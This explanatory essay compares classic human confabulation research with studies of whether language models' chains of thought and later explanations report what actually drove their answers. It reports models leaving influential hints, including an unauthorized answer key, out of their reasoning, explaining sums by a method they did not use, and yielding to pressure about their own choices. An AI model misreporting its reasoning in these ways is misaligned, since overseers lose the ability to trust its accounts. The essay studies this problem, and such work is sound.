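How early the answer settles depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science expertise. At each point in the chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer by probing its activations, by forcing it to answer, and by asking a second language model that saw only the text so far.

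On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the first word, long before the text revealed the answer. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarized this as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the text reader's did. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on recall and 0.012 on science, so on science questions the text revealed the answer about as fast as the network reached it. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS (0.435 on recall and 0.227 on science), whose text lagged somewhat even on the harder science questions.

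Individual cases show both patterns. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe gave the same answer with over 90% confidence throughout. On a question about Python 3, the probe's top answer was at first one that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about how the versions differ, and both the text and the probe's top answer changed to another option.

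Steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization were about twice as common in chains where the probe wasn't confident throughout (4.5% of steps against 2.0%). These steps may therefore reflect real uncertainty, at least for the question as a whole. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when these steps occurred and when the probe's prediction changed.

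A question that is hard for one model may be easy for another. With the smallest model in the DeepSeek family, the probe's accuracy began near chance on the same recall questions that the largest model seemed to answer immediately. As models improve, more questions will presumably become easy.

These experiments show when the answer can be predicted, but not whether the model uses the reasoning it writes. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* by altering one step in a chain of reasoning that had led to a right answer, deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue. Gemma 2 9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning puzzles.

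The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the mathematics problems and inserted false claims elsewhere, so they also ran the missing combinations. False claims led to errors in only 6.5% of cases in school mathematics, while changed numbers led to errors in 64.5% of cases in hard arithmetic. Difficulty was the main influence, which fits the view that a forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation without written steps.

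### Confident first answers

Two questions can be equally hard and still differ in how strongly the model favors one answer at the start. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this from the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that a model gives to the $n$ options before any reasoning. They used normalized entropy,

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i,$$

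which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when every option is equally likely. With four options, a split of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% gives about 0.12.

They studied Mistral-7B most closely, on common-sense questions. Reasoning tended to leave its confident first answers in place, whether right or wrong, while less confident answers changed more. People in Bago and De Neys's experiments followed the same pattern. Reasoning was least useful where the model was confident and wrong, and it lowered accuracy over the whole set from 71% to 69%. On algebra problems, where the model's first answers were poor, reasoning raised accuracy from 22% to 34%.

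Wan and colleagues also gave one model a chain of thought that another model had written to support a different answer. On the common-sense questions, when OLMo2-7B's own first answer was weak, it adopted the answer Mistral's reasoning supported 78% of the time, compared with 50% when its first answer was strong. When Mistral was given OLMo2-7B's reasoning, the figures were 83% and 51%.

Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a confident error can persist for a simpler reason. A model that has learned something false may give the wrong answer immediately and then repeat the falsehood in its reasoning, without any bias toward its first answer. Consistent with this explanation, reasoning improved Mistral's accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions by about seven points when the researchers supplied the necessary facts, compared with three or four points when they didn't.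 Llama 3 8B showed a similar difference, but OLMo2 did not. The exchange of chains is better evidence that a first answer has some influence of its own, because the model receives reasoning that it didn't write.

These models had seven or eight billion parameters and no special training to reason at length, so results from them may be weak evidence about models that often backtrack.

### Reading and altering the early answer

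In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of five small models from the last token before the chain of thought. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, social behavior, sports and logic. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were at least 0.99 for anachronisms and social behavior and between 0.81 and 0.96 for sports. For logic, where written reasoning improved accuracy most, they were only 0.69 to 0.88.

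A probe might pick up information that the model never uses. To check, Cox and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward the opposite answer while it wrote. This changed the final answer more often than an equal push in a random direction. Some of the resulting chains of thought contained invented facts. After a push toward "plausible" on a sports question, one model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. Other chains stated only true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

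Cox and colleagues caution that the push continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have acted partly on the answer itself, not on an earlier commitment. The push also had little effect on the one model they tested that was trained in long reasoning. The probe may not detect an answer, because when they translated its direction into words, they got general concepts such as "impossible". A model could form an impression that an event is impossible, reason about it properly and reach the same conclusion.

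### When reasoning makes models more honest

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) compares forced answers to moral questions with reasoned ones. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake will cost the user a raise. The model recommends honesty or deception, and the researchers vary the size of the raise from $1,000 to $100,000.

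When the models had to answer at once, they leaned toward honesty about 80% of the time. Several model families leaned further toward it when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. In people, the effect seems to go the other way. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments by Capraro in which time pressure made people more honest. The comparison is loose because Capraro's participants decided whether to deceive someone, while the models only gave advice.

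Yuan and colleagues doubt that the models had thought of good arguments for honesty. They gave another model the reasoning with the final decision removed and asked it to predict the recommendation. It was right for about 97% of the chains that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception. They describe the second figure as no better than chance, but this understates how much the reasoning revealed about the recommendation. Random guessing would get 50% on both kinds, and the predictor got about 75% overall. Still, nearly half of the deceptive recommendations followed reasoning that seemed to be heading toward honesty.

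They propose that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. Rewording the dilemma, running the model again or adding random noise to its activations all turned deceptive recommendations into honest ones more often than the reverse. A long chain of thought may work partly by disturbing the model in a similar way, after which it tends to settle on the more stable answer. Their evidence makes this plausible, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the written arguments caused the change, though they may also have had some influence.

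### What an unchanged answer leaves open

An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. Someone who answers "engineer" in two seconds may then do a real check that could have led her to "boxer", or she may defend "engineer" whatever the numbers are. The two-response paradigm records only that the answers match, so it can't distinguish these cases. It also can't show whether she reasoned at all the second time. People who kept their answers spent less time on the second one, and some may just have repeated themselves without any post-hoc reasoning.

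With models, researchers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Cox and colleagues replaced chains of thought with a row of dots, and in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task the answer changed at most 20% of the time. By Lanham's standard, most of that reasoning was post-hoc. But when they replaced the chains with ones containing a misleading mistake, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, although reasoning had barely helped most of them on that task. A model may not need its reasoning to reach an answer, and may still change its answer when the reasoning supports a different one.

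A model can keep its first answer without ignoring the reasoning it wrote. Wan and colleagues found that models kept their first answer after reasoning mostly when they had been confident at the start. Final answers that contradicted the model's own reasoning occurred mostly when it had been unsure.

When an answer survives a planted error, the model may have ignored the altered step, which suggests that the text didn't affect the answer, or it may have corrected the error, which suggests that it was using the text. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the surviving cases, and the proportion it classed as ignored ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the wording of the instructions. Two people who classified a sample by hand agreed on 97% of it, and they classed as ignored many cases that the main set of automatic labels had counted as corrections.

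## Do people know why they chose?

People may be unable to name what caused their answer, even if it came early or survived further thought. In the classic experiments, researchers looked for something that affected people's choices and checked whether people mentioned it when giving their reasons.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passersby in a store which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while testing whether smell influenced shoppers, and they also saw a position effect with four different nightgowns.

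In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Such pairs raised the share of students who gave the targeted answer (in this case, Tide) from 10% to 20% on average. Most students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of them were probably right, since about half of those who gave a targeted answer would have given it anyway.

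People also named influences that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched in quiet.

In the study that most clearly parallels rationalization, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Students who saw the cold version disliked him, and most of them also found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They said these features had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they rated the features. In fact, their dislike had produced the opinions they gave as reasons for it.

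These failures don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In other studies, the hidden influence may have been only one of several causes, and people who named a different cause may have picked a more important one. That explanation is less convincing for the stockings, which differed only in position.

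### Theories about causes

Nisbett and Wilson explain that people asked for a reason judge what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, rather than recalling how they decided. They base this judgment on beliefs they mostly share with the people around them. Sheerness is a plausible reason to like a pair of stockings, but the pair's position on a table is not. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because of the people there may only have asked herself why people enjoy parties, then checked that none of her enemies had come.

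If this is right, people will report the real cause whenever it happens to be plausible. Outsiders who know only the basic facts should do just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions in an experiment described in the 1977 paper. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counselor. Some versions of the file mentioned that the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had been in a car accident or had spilled coffee during her interview, and some readers expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each of these five facts had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how each fact would influence the ratings.

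| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Most people share clear ideas about what makes someone seem intelligent, and the readers' reports about this quality were almost perfectly accurate, but so were the observers' guesses, at 0.98. For the other three qualities, the readers' reports had little or no positive relation to the real effects but still closely matched the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

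That standard is a good one, but this experiment was a weak test of it. Each correlation rests on five facts, with figures averaged over many readers. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so the researchers couldn't tell which facts had influenced her. The experiment could therefore show that readers were wrong on average, but not whether a reader knew something about herself that set her apart from other people.

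### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Some brain surgery patients have explained choices whose causes they couldn't have known. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the bundle of nerve fibers that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand and usually can't speak.

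In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The snow scene had reached only his right hemisphere, but his left hemisphere produced the explanation. Gazzaniga later gave the name "interpreter" to the left-hemisphere process he believes makes up such explanations.

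The case shows that a person can explain his actions fluently but wrongly, without seeming to guess. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in other people, because the surgery had removed the connection that might have carried the right answer.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got similar explanations from people with intact brains. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Johansson and colleagues use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice the swap.

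People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps when they happened. The figure rises to 26% at most if it includes swaps they picked out in an interview afterwards, some of which may have been guesses. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to detect than swaps between similar ones. Of the people who missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick.

Some of the reasons fit only the swapped-in face, as when a person who had chosen a blond woman said he liked the dark hair in the photo he was shown. Others fit only the original choice, as when someone praised the woman's smile, though the woman in the swapped-in photo wasn't smiling. Many, such as "she has a nice face", fit either. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference between the two groups in emotion, detail or certainty.

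Choice blindness occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) let people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the containers before they tasted or smelled their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

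Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm, because people's explanations for real and swapped choices looked so alike. Their results show that a listener can't use confidence or detail to tell a true explanation from a false one, but they don't establish that most explanations are confabulated. A person explaining her real choice may remember something about it, while a person holding the wrong photograph believes she chose that face and may just describe what is attractive about it. The choices also had no consequences, and Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps at once if told to look for them.

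### Did the stocking study test introspection?

Some philosophers object that the shoppers' failure was not a failure of introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states. Nisbett and Wilson denied that people have access to the processes that produce their sensations and attitudes, not that people know the sensations and attitudes themselves.

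*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that skeptics who cite the stocking study wrongly expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself. It also argues that they confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back on the past.

Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers handled the stockings from left to right and put off choosing until they had felt them all. A shopper who did this may know that the last pair seemed softest as she held it, but she can't observe that it seemed softest because it came last. The researchers could detect the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers.

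A commentary printed with *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) similarly criticizes the stocking study as a case of "degraded conditions", because the shoppers had no reason in mind for introspection to detect. It says that a fair test would use people who do have a reason and an experimenter who knows that reason, though this would be much harder to arrange.

The self-knowledge claim is still true of the shoppers despite both objections, because their explanations left out a cause that mattered, whether or not introspection could have found it. The objections are stronger as reasons not to generalize from the shoppers. Most choices involve options that really differ, so the people who make them may well have reasons to report.

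### Fitting a model to each person's choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) came close to running the test that the commentary asked for. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two movies. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them and what method they had used to decide.

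To find out what had really mattered, Morris and colleagues fitted mathematical models to each person's choices. In the fullest model, a person gives each attribute a weight $w_k$ between −1 and 1, multiplies it by the option's score $x_k$ on that attribute, and adds up the results:

$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k x_k, \qquad P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_A - V_B)}}.$$

$\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value. For example, suppose home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, home B scores 0.4 and 0.9, and they are otherwise equal. A person with weights of 0.75 on size and 0.20 on the kitchen values A at 0.64 and B at 0.48. With $\beta = 4$, she picks A about 65% of the time. If her two weights were swapped, she would pick A only about 14% of the time. A hundred choices with different combinations of attributes therefore reveal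 much more about her weights than a single choice does.

Not everyone does this much arithmetic. Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts: considering only one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts, and noting only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. These combine into six possible methods, including the full calculation. The fitting procedure estimates how probable each method is given a person's choices, and penalizes the more flexible methods because they can fit almost any pattern. When the researchers tried the procedure on simulated people whose methods they knew, it identified the right shortcuts in more than 80% of cases. About 40% of the real participants used the full calculation. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they may have underestimated how well people knew how they made their choices.

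For each person, the researchers then correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. Excluding people who used only one attribute, which is easy to report, lowered these figures only slightly. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly identified their full method, compared with 17% by chance. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of only 0.44, but they predicted the accuracy of the reports about methods almost exactly.

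A high correlation doesn't show that people introspect, because they might work out their weights from general knowledge or from watching themselves choose. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired each new participant with one of the original ones. These observers saw their partner's options and choices, clicked the same buttons, and answered the same questions about how their partner had decided. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

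The observers still did worse than the people who had made the choices. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes, compared with 0.80 for the choosers, and about 0.32 for movies, compared with 0.57. They were also less likely to identify the full method. This comparison was stricter than the one in the job-applicant experiment, where observers knew only the bare facts.

The advantage could still come from private knowledge other than introspection, such as remembering that one has always hated small homes. Morris and colleagues doubt this explains everything, since people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their partners demographically did no better than other observers. A more basic possibility is that some people made a plan, such as going by price, and remembered it. A remembered plan would still be a true account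 of how someone chose, but Nisbett and Wilson already allowed that people know their own intentions better than outsiders do, so their theory can accommodate much of this result. The result doesn't fit their broader claim that self-reports are generally no better than outsiders' guesses.

The results also don't contradict the stocking finding. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and every attribute in the table was a respectable reason for choosing. They never asked about an influence like position. They also excluded people who chose the same side on more than 80% of trials, which is a sensible way to remove careless participants but also removes the people most affected by position.

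Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) found less self-knowledge in a similar task. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, they had people make 14 choices among sets of three high schools and then report how much each of seven attributes had counted. The average correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to people's choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across four studies, and parents of teenagers did no better than a general sample. In the first three studies, simulated people who followed their reported weights exactly had correlations of 0.77 to 0.79, so measurement error explains only part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

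These correlations aren't directly comparable with those for homes and movies. Morris and colleagues compared each person's weights with one another, so participants got credit for knowing that they cared more about the things most people care about. Cash and Oppenheimer compared weights across people, one attribute at a time. That test is harder because the correlation for graduation rates, for example, is high only if people who say they care more than others about them really do. Even so, the reported weights predicted the same choice as the fitted ones about four times out of five.

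### When people's reasons are accurate

People's accounts of their choices are sometimes accurate and sometimes invented. They tend to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. For example, if a stranger walks up and hits you, you will know that this is why you dislike him.

Formal training also helps people describe how they choose. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say roughly how they weigh the evidence when they make a diagnosis or assess a stock. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that these professionals are recalling rules they learned, and could have given the same answers before seeing any cases. Making a plan and paying attention while choosing probably also help, though nobody has shown that attention made the participants in the home and movie studies more accurate.

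People tend to misreport influences that seem irrelevant to their choice, such as the order of the options or a number they have just heard. They also overlook the effects of things that didn't happen. A man may sense that a colleague dislikes him because she never greets him, but attribute the feeling to some harmless remark she made. Small causes of large effects are also easy to miss. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress or anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlooked overheated rooms and irregular hours. Nisbett and Wilson expect all these errors to grow with time, as people forget what was in front of them and rely more on stock explanations.

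People's sense that they know why they chose something is not good evidence that they do. In the home and movie studies, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as more introspective were not reliably more accurate.

Plausibility can also mislead, because a plausible cause comes to mind whether or not it had any effect. Most people accept harm as a reason to condemn an act. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, someone who condemns Julie and Mark will tend to mention harm even if something else led to her verdict. Her explanation may be true, but her giving it is little evidence that it is.

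## Do models report what produced their answers?

Reasoning that a language model writes before its answer can help produce that answer, because the model uses the reasoning as input. An explanation requested later can't, because the answer has already been written. The shoppers in the stocking study and the people who defended a photograph they had rejected also gave their reasons afterwards, so a model's later explanation matches the classic human studies more closely than a chain of thought does. A chain of thought is more like a person thinking aloud while she decides.

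An explanation given after the answer may still be true. While writing it, the model can draw on the activations it computed for the question, which may hold some trace of how it reached the answer. But the explanation doesn't have to use that trace. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), models gave reasons for whichever choice random sampling had produced, and their giving those reasons is not evidence that the reasons caused the choice.

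### Explaining an answer already given

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The model used parallel routes, one estimating the sum and another using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Barez and colleagues list this case among the failures of chain-of-thought reasoning, but the model had answered in one word and wrote its explanation only when asked.

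The model learned to add through whatever weight changes made the right number more probable, but it learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the one. Nisbett and Wilson's account of human explanations fits this case well, since the model gave the standard theory of how someone would do the sum. This is only one sum and one model, and the tracing method recovers only part of what a network computes. Still, it is unusually direct evidence for the self-knowledge claim, because the researchers could compare the model's explanation with the computation they traced.

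*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested choice blindness in people and models. Fifty online raters compared pairs of AI replies and picked the better one, a common way of collecting training data. On four trials per rater, the page asking for their reasons presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. The raters noticed 9% of the 200 switches, a rate similar to that found with faces. One rater picked a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the rater praised it as specific and accurate. Some raters may have noticed more than they said, since nine reported no switch during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

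Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of replies. Each model picked one reply from a pair and gave its reasons. The experimenter then thanked the model for preferring the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Models were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak.

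The models had an easier test than the human raters, so these rates may overstate how much less choice-blind models are than people. The models' choice and reasons were still in the text, so they could catch the error by rereading, while the raters could see only the switched reply. Wu therefore repeated the test with the model's first answer cut to a bare label. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, the source of the abstract's "over 50%" figure. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and six caught nearly every error in both versions. Even a bare label records the choice, so neither version shows whether a model knows anything about its choice beyond what it can read.

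A model may also accept a false statement about its choice because it tends to agree with people. In another condition, the experimenter named the model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind. Among thirteen models, some of which had almost always corrected the false statement, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. People in choice blindness experiments may be polite too, but nobody pressed them to give up their choice.

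### Acting on a stated reason

If a manager says she rejected an applicant because the file had no references, someone can test that reason by adding references and asking her again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this kind of test on small open models. Each model saw a factual question with four or six candidate answers and a short profile of each. It picked an answer, then said which rival it had ruled out and what that rival's profile lacked.

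In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence stating that the director died in 2010, and the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. The sentence was false and came from another film's profile, but the only reason the model had given for ruling out the film was that the information was missing. When Rastogi instead added a sentence about Chilean football, the model kept its original answer.

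This clear result wasn't typical. When three models chose among four candidates, supplying the missing fact changed more choices than adding an irrelevant sentence. Cases in which only the missing fact changed the choice were about 3.6 times as common as cases in which only the irrelevant sentence did (uncertainty range 1.5 to 8.3). The difference was not statistically reliable when the same models chose among six candidates, or when three other models chose among four.

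The strongest effect in the study depended on which candidate Rastogi edited, not on the content of the reason. With six candidates, adding an irrelevant sentence to the rival the model had named changed the choice more often than adding it to a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. The named rival may have been a close second that was easy to move into first place. Rastogi found no support for this explanation, but could check it in only one model, using nine informative cases. The models' explanations therefore seem to carry some information about which rival mattered, but less about why it mattered.

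About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Such a complaint could still identify the real cause of the model's choice if the model had misread the profile and acted on the misreading.

### The hint test

Researchers usually test reasoning written before the answer by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer, then checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. In one version of a 2023 test, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always in the same position, such as option B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern on the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models defended the option they picked and never mentioned its position. The shoppers in the stocking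 study didn't mention position either, though they gave their reasons after choosing.

Later versions mostly state the hint outright. The researchers ask a question without a hint, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and calculate

$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

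In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

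In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, the newest from around the start of 2026. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a statement that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, and an answer key obtained through unauthorized access. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 7,161 (69.7%) of them.

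The higher rates for newer models can't be compared directly with Chen's, because Young also got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Chen's figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the new test counted more kinds of statements as acknowledgment, and the model itself may have changed.

The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. For the main figures, Young had a language model judge whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. A looser check searched for phrases that suggested acknowledgment and sent only the reasoning chains without them to a panel of three other models.

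| Model | Chen's test | Young's test, main judge | Young's test, looser check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | not tested | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | not tested | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | not tested | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | not tested | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | not tested | 39.7% | 37.1% |

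The two checks differed most on the professor's opinion. The looser check counted an acknowledgment in 97.3% of these cases, and the main judge did in 53.9%. Models seem to have mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without presenting the opinion as a reason for their answer, even though it had determined that answer.

Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. By the main judge's count, they acknowledged the unauthorized answer key 79.4% of the time, but the statement about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. They acknowledged the professor's opinion much less often than the answer key, though one might expect the opposite if models simply reported plausible causes, as Nisbett and Wilson think people do. A model's size was a poor predictor of how often it acknowledged hints.

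A switch to the hinted answer doesn't prove that the hint caused it. An unsure model may change its answer whenever the wording changes, as some of Rastogi's models did after an irrelevant sentence. In those cases, leaving the hint out of the reasoning would not hide an influence. Young did not use an irrelevant hint as a control, so some of the apparent omissions may be cases where the hint had no influence.

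Young also compared the chain of thought with the final reply, which is the part most users read. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of chains but only 28.6% of replies. For GPT-OSS 120B, it found them in 93% of chains and no replies. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment, but the instructions asked only for a choice among four options, and a reply that gives just the choice also leaves out almost all the other reasoning. Whatever the reason, someone who sees only the reply learns much less about the hint than someone who can read the chain.

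### Is leaving out a hint a false account?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats an incomplete account as a false one. Any readable account of a network's computation leaves things out, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe reasoning the model used.

They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, with at least 80% of the chains behind a switched answer leaving out the hint. Replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In another test, they trained a model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its immediate answer changed. For one of the three models, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

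The most informative test separated two routes by which a hint can act. It can change the answer directly, or it can change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. Write $q$ for the question and $c$ for the chain the model writes without a hint, $q_h$ for the question with the hint and $c_h$ for the chain the model then writes, and $a_h$ for the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

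$$\text{direct effect} = P(a_h \mid q_h, c) - P(a_h \mid q, c),$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P(a_h \mid q, c_h) - P(a_h \mid q, c).$$

As an invented example, suppose a model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time without the hint. If researchers show it the hint but make it use the chain of thought it wrote without the hint, the rate is 35%, so the direct effect is 25 percentage points. If they remove the hint but keep the chain of thought the model wrote after seeing it, the rate is 50%, so the indirect effect is 40 points.

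Zaman and Srivastava found a reliable indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions when the hint was a professor's opinion, even though the chains never mentioned the hint. The chains had this effect partly by making the other options less likely. When the hint was an answer key in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. A reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, had a negative indirect effect with that hint, meaning that its chain moved it away from the hinted answer.

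So these chains often did affect the answers. But the steering claim also predicts chains that would not have argued for the hinted answer without the hint. Such a chain shows the reader a real cause of the answer, but not why the reasoning went that way. Similarly, a shopper who knew that the last pair of stockings felt softest, but not why, would have had only part of the explanation for their choice.

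Zaman and Srivastava also ran each question many times, and counted how often at least one of $k$ chains mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and sixteen attempts, one model reached about 90%. They infer that much of the missing acknowledgment comes from compression, since another attempt may include what the last one left out. The figure sounds better than it is. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of sixteen does is

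$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

A model could therefore reach about 90% while leaving out the hint in seven of every eight chains. They reply that if mentions were luck, repeated sampling should have helped with every kind of hint, but for the small models it barely helped with the metadata or with a visual marker on the hinted option. But even if mentions were luck, sixteen attempts wouldn't help much with hints that a model almost never mentions.

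The judge used to detect whether a chain mentioned a hint was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the chains it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the chains that did. With sixteen attempts, it had sixteen chances to flag a chain by mistake. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and the results held, so those findings are better supported.

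The rest of the disagreement is largely about what an explanation must include. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful chain of thought needn't describe every internal computation, but they require it to disclose all the critical causes. A hint that changes the answer seems critical by any definition. If faithfulness is a matter of degree, a chain that leaves out the hint but contains steps the model relied on is partly faithful. That may be enough for someone checking a proof, but not for someone who wants to know whether an outside influence decided the answer.

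### Moral reasons before and after the verdict

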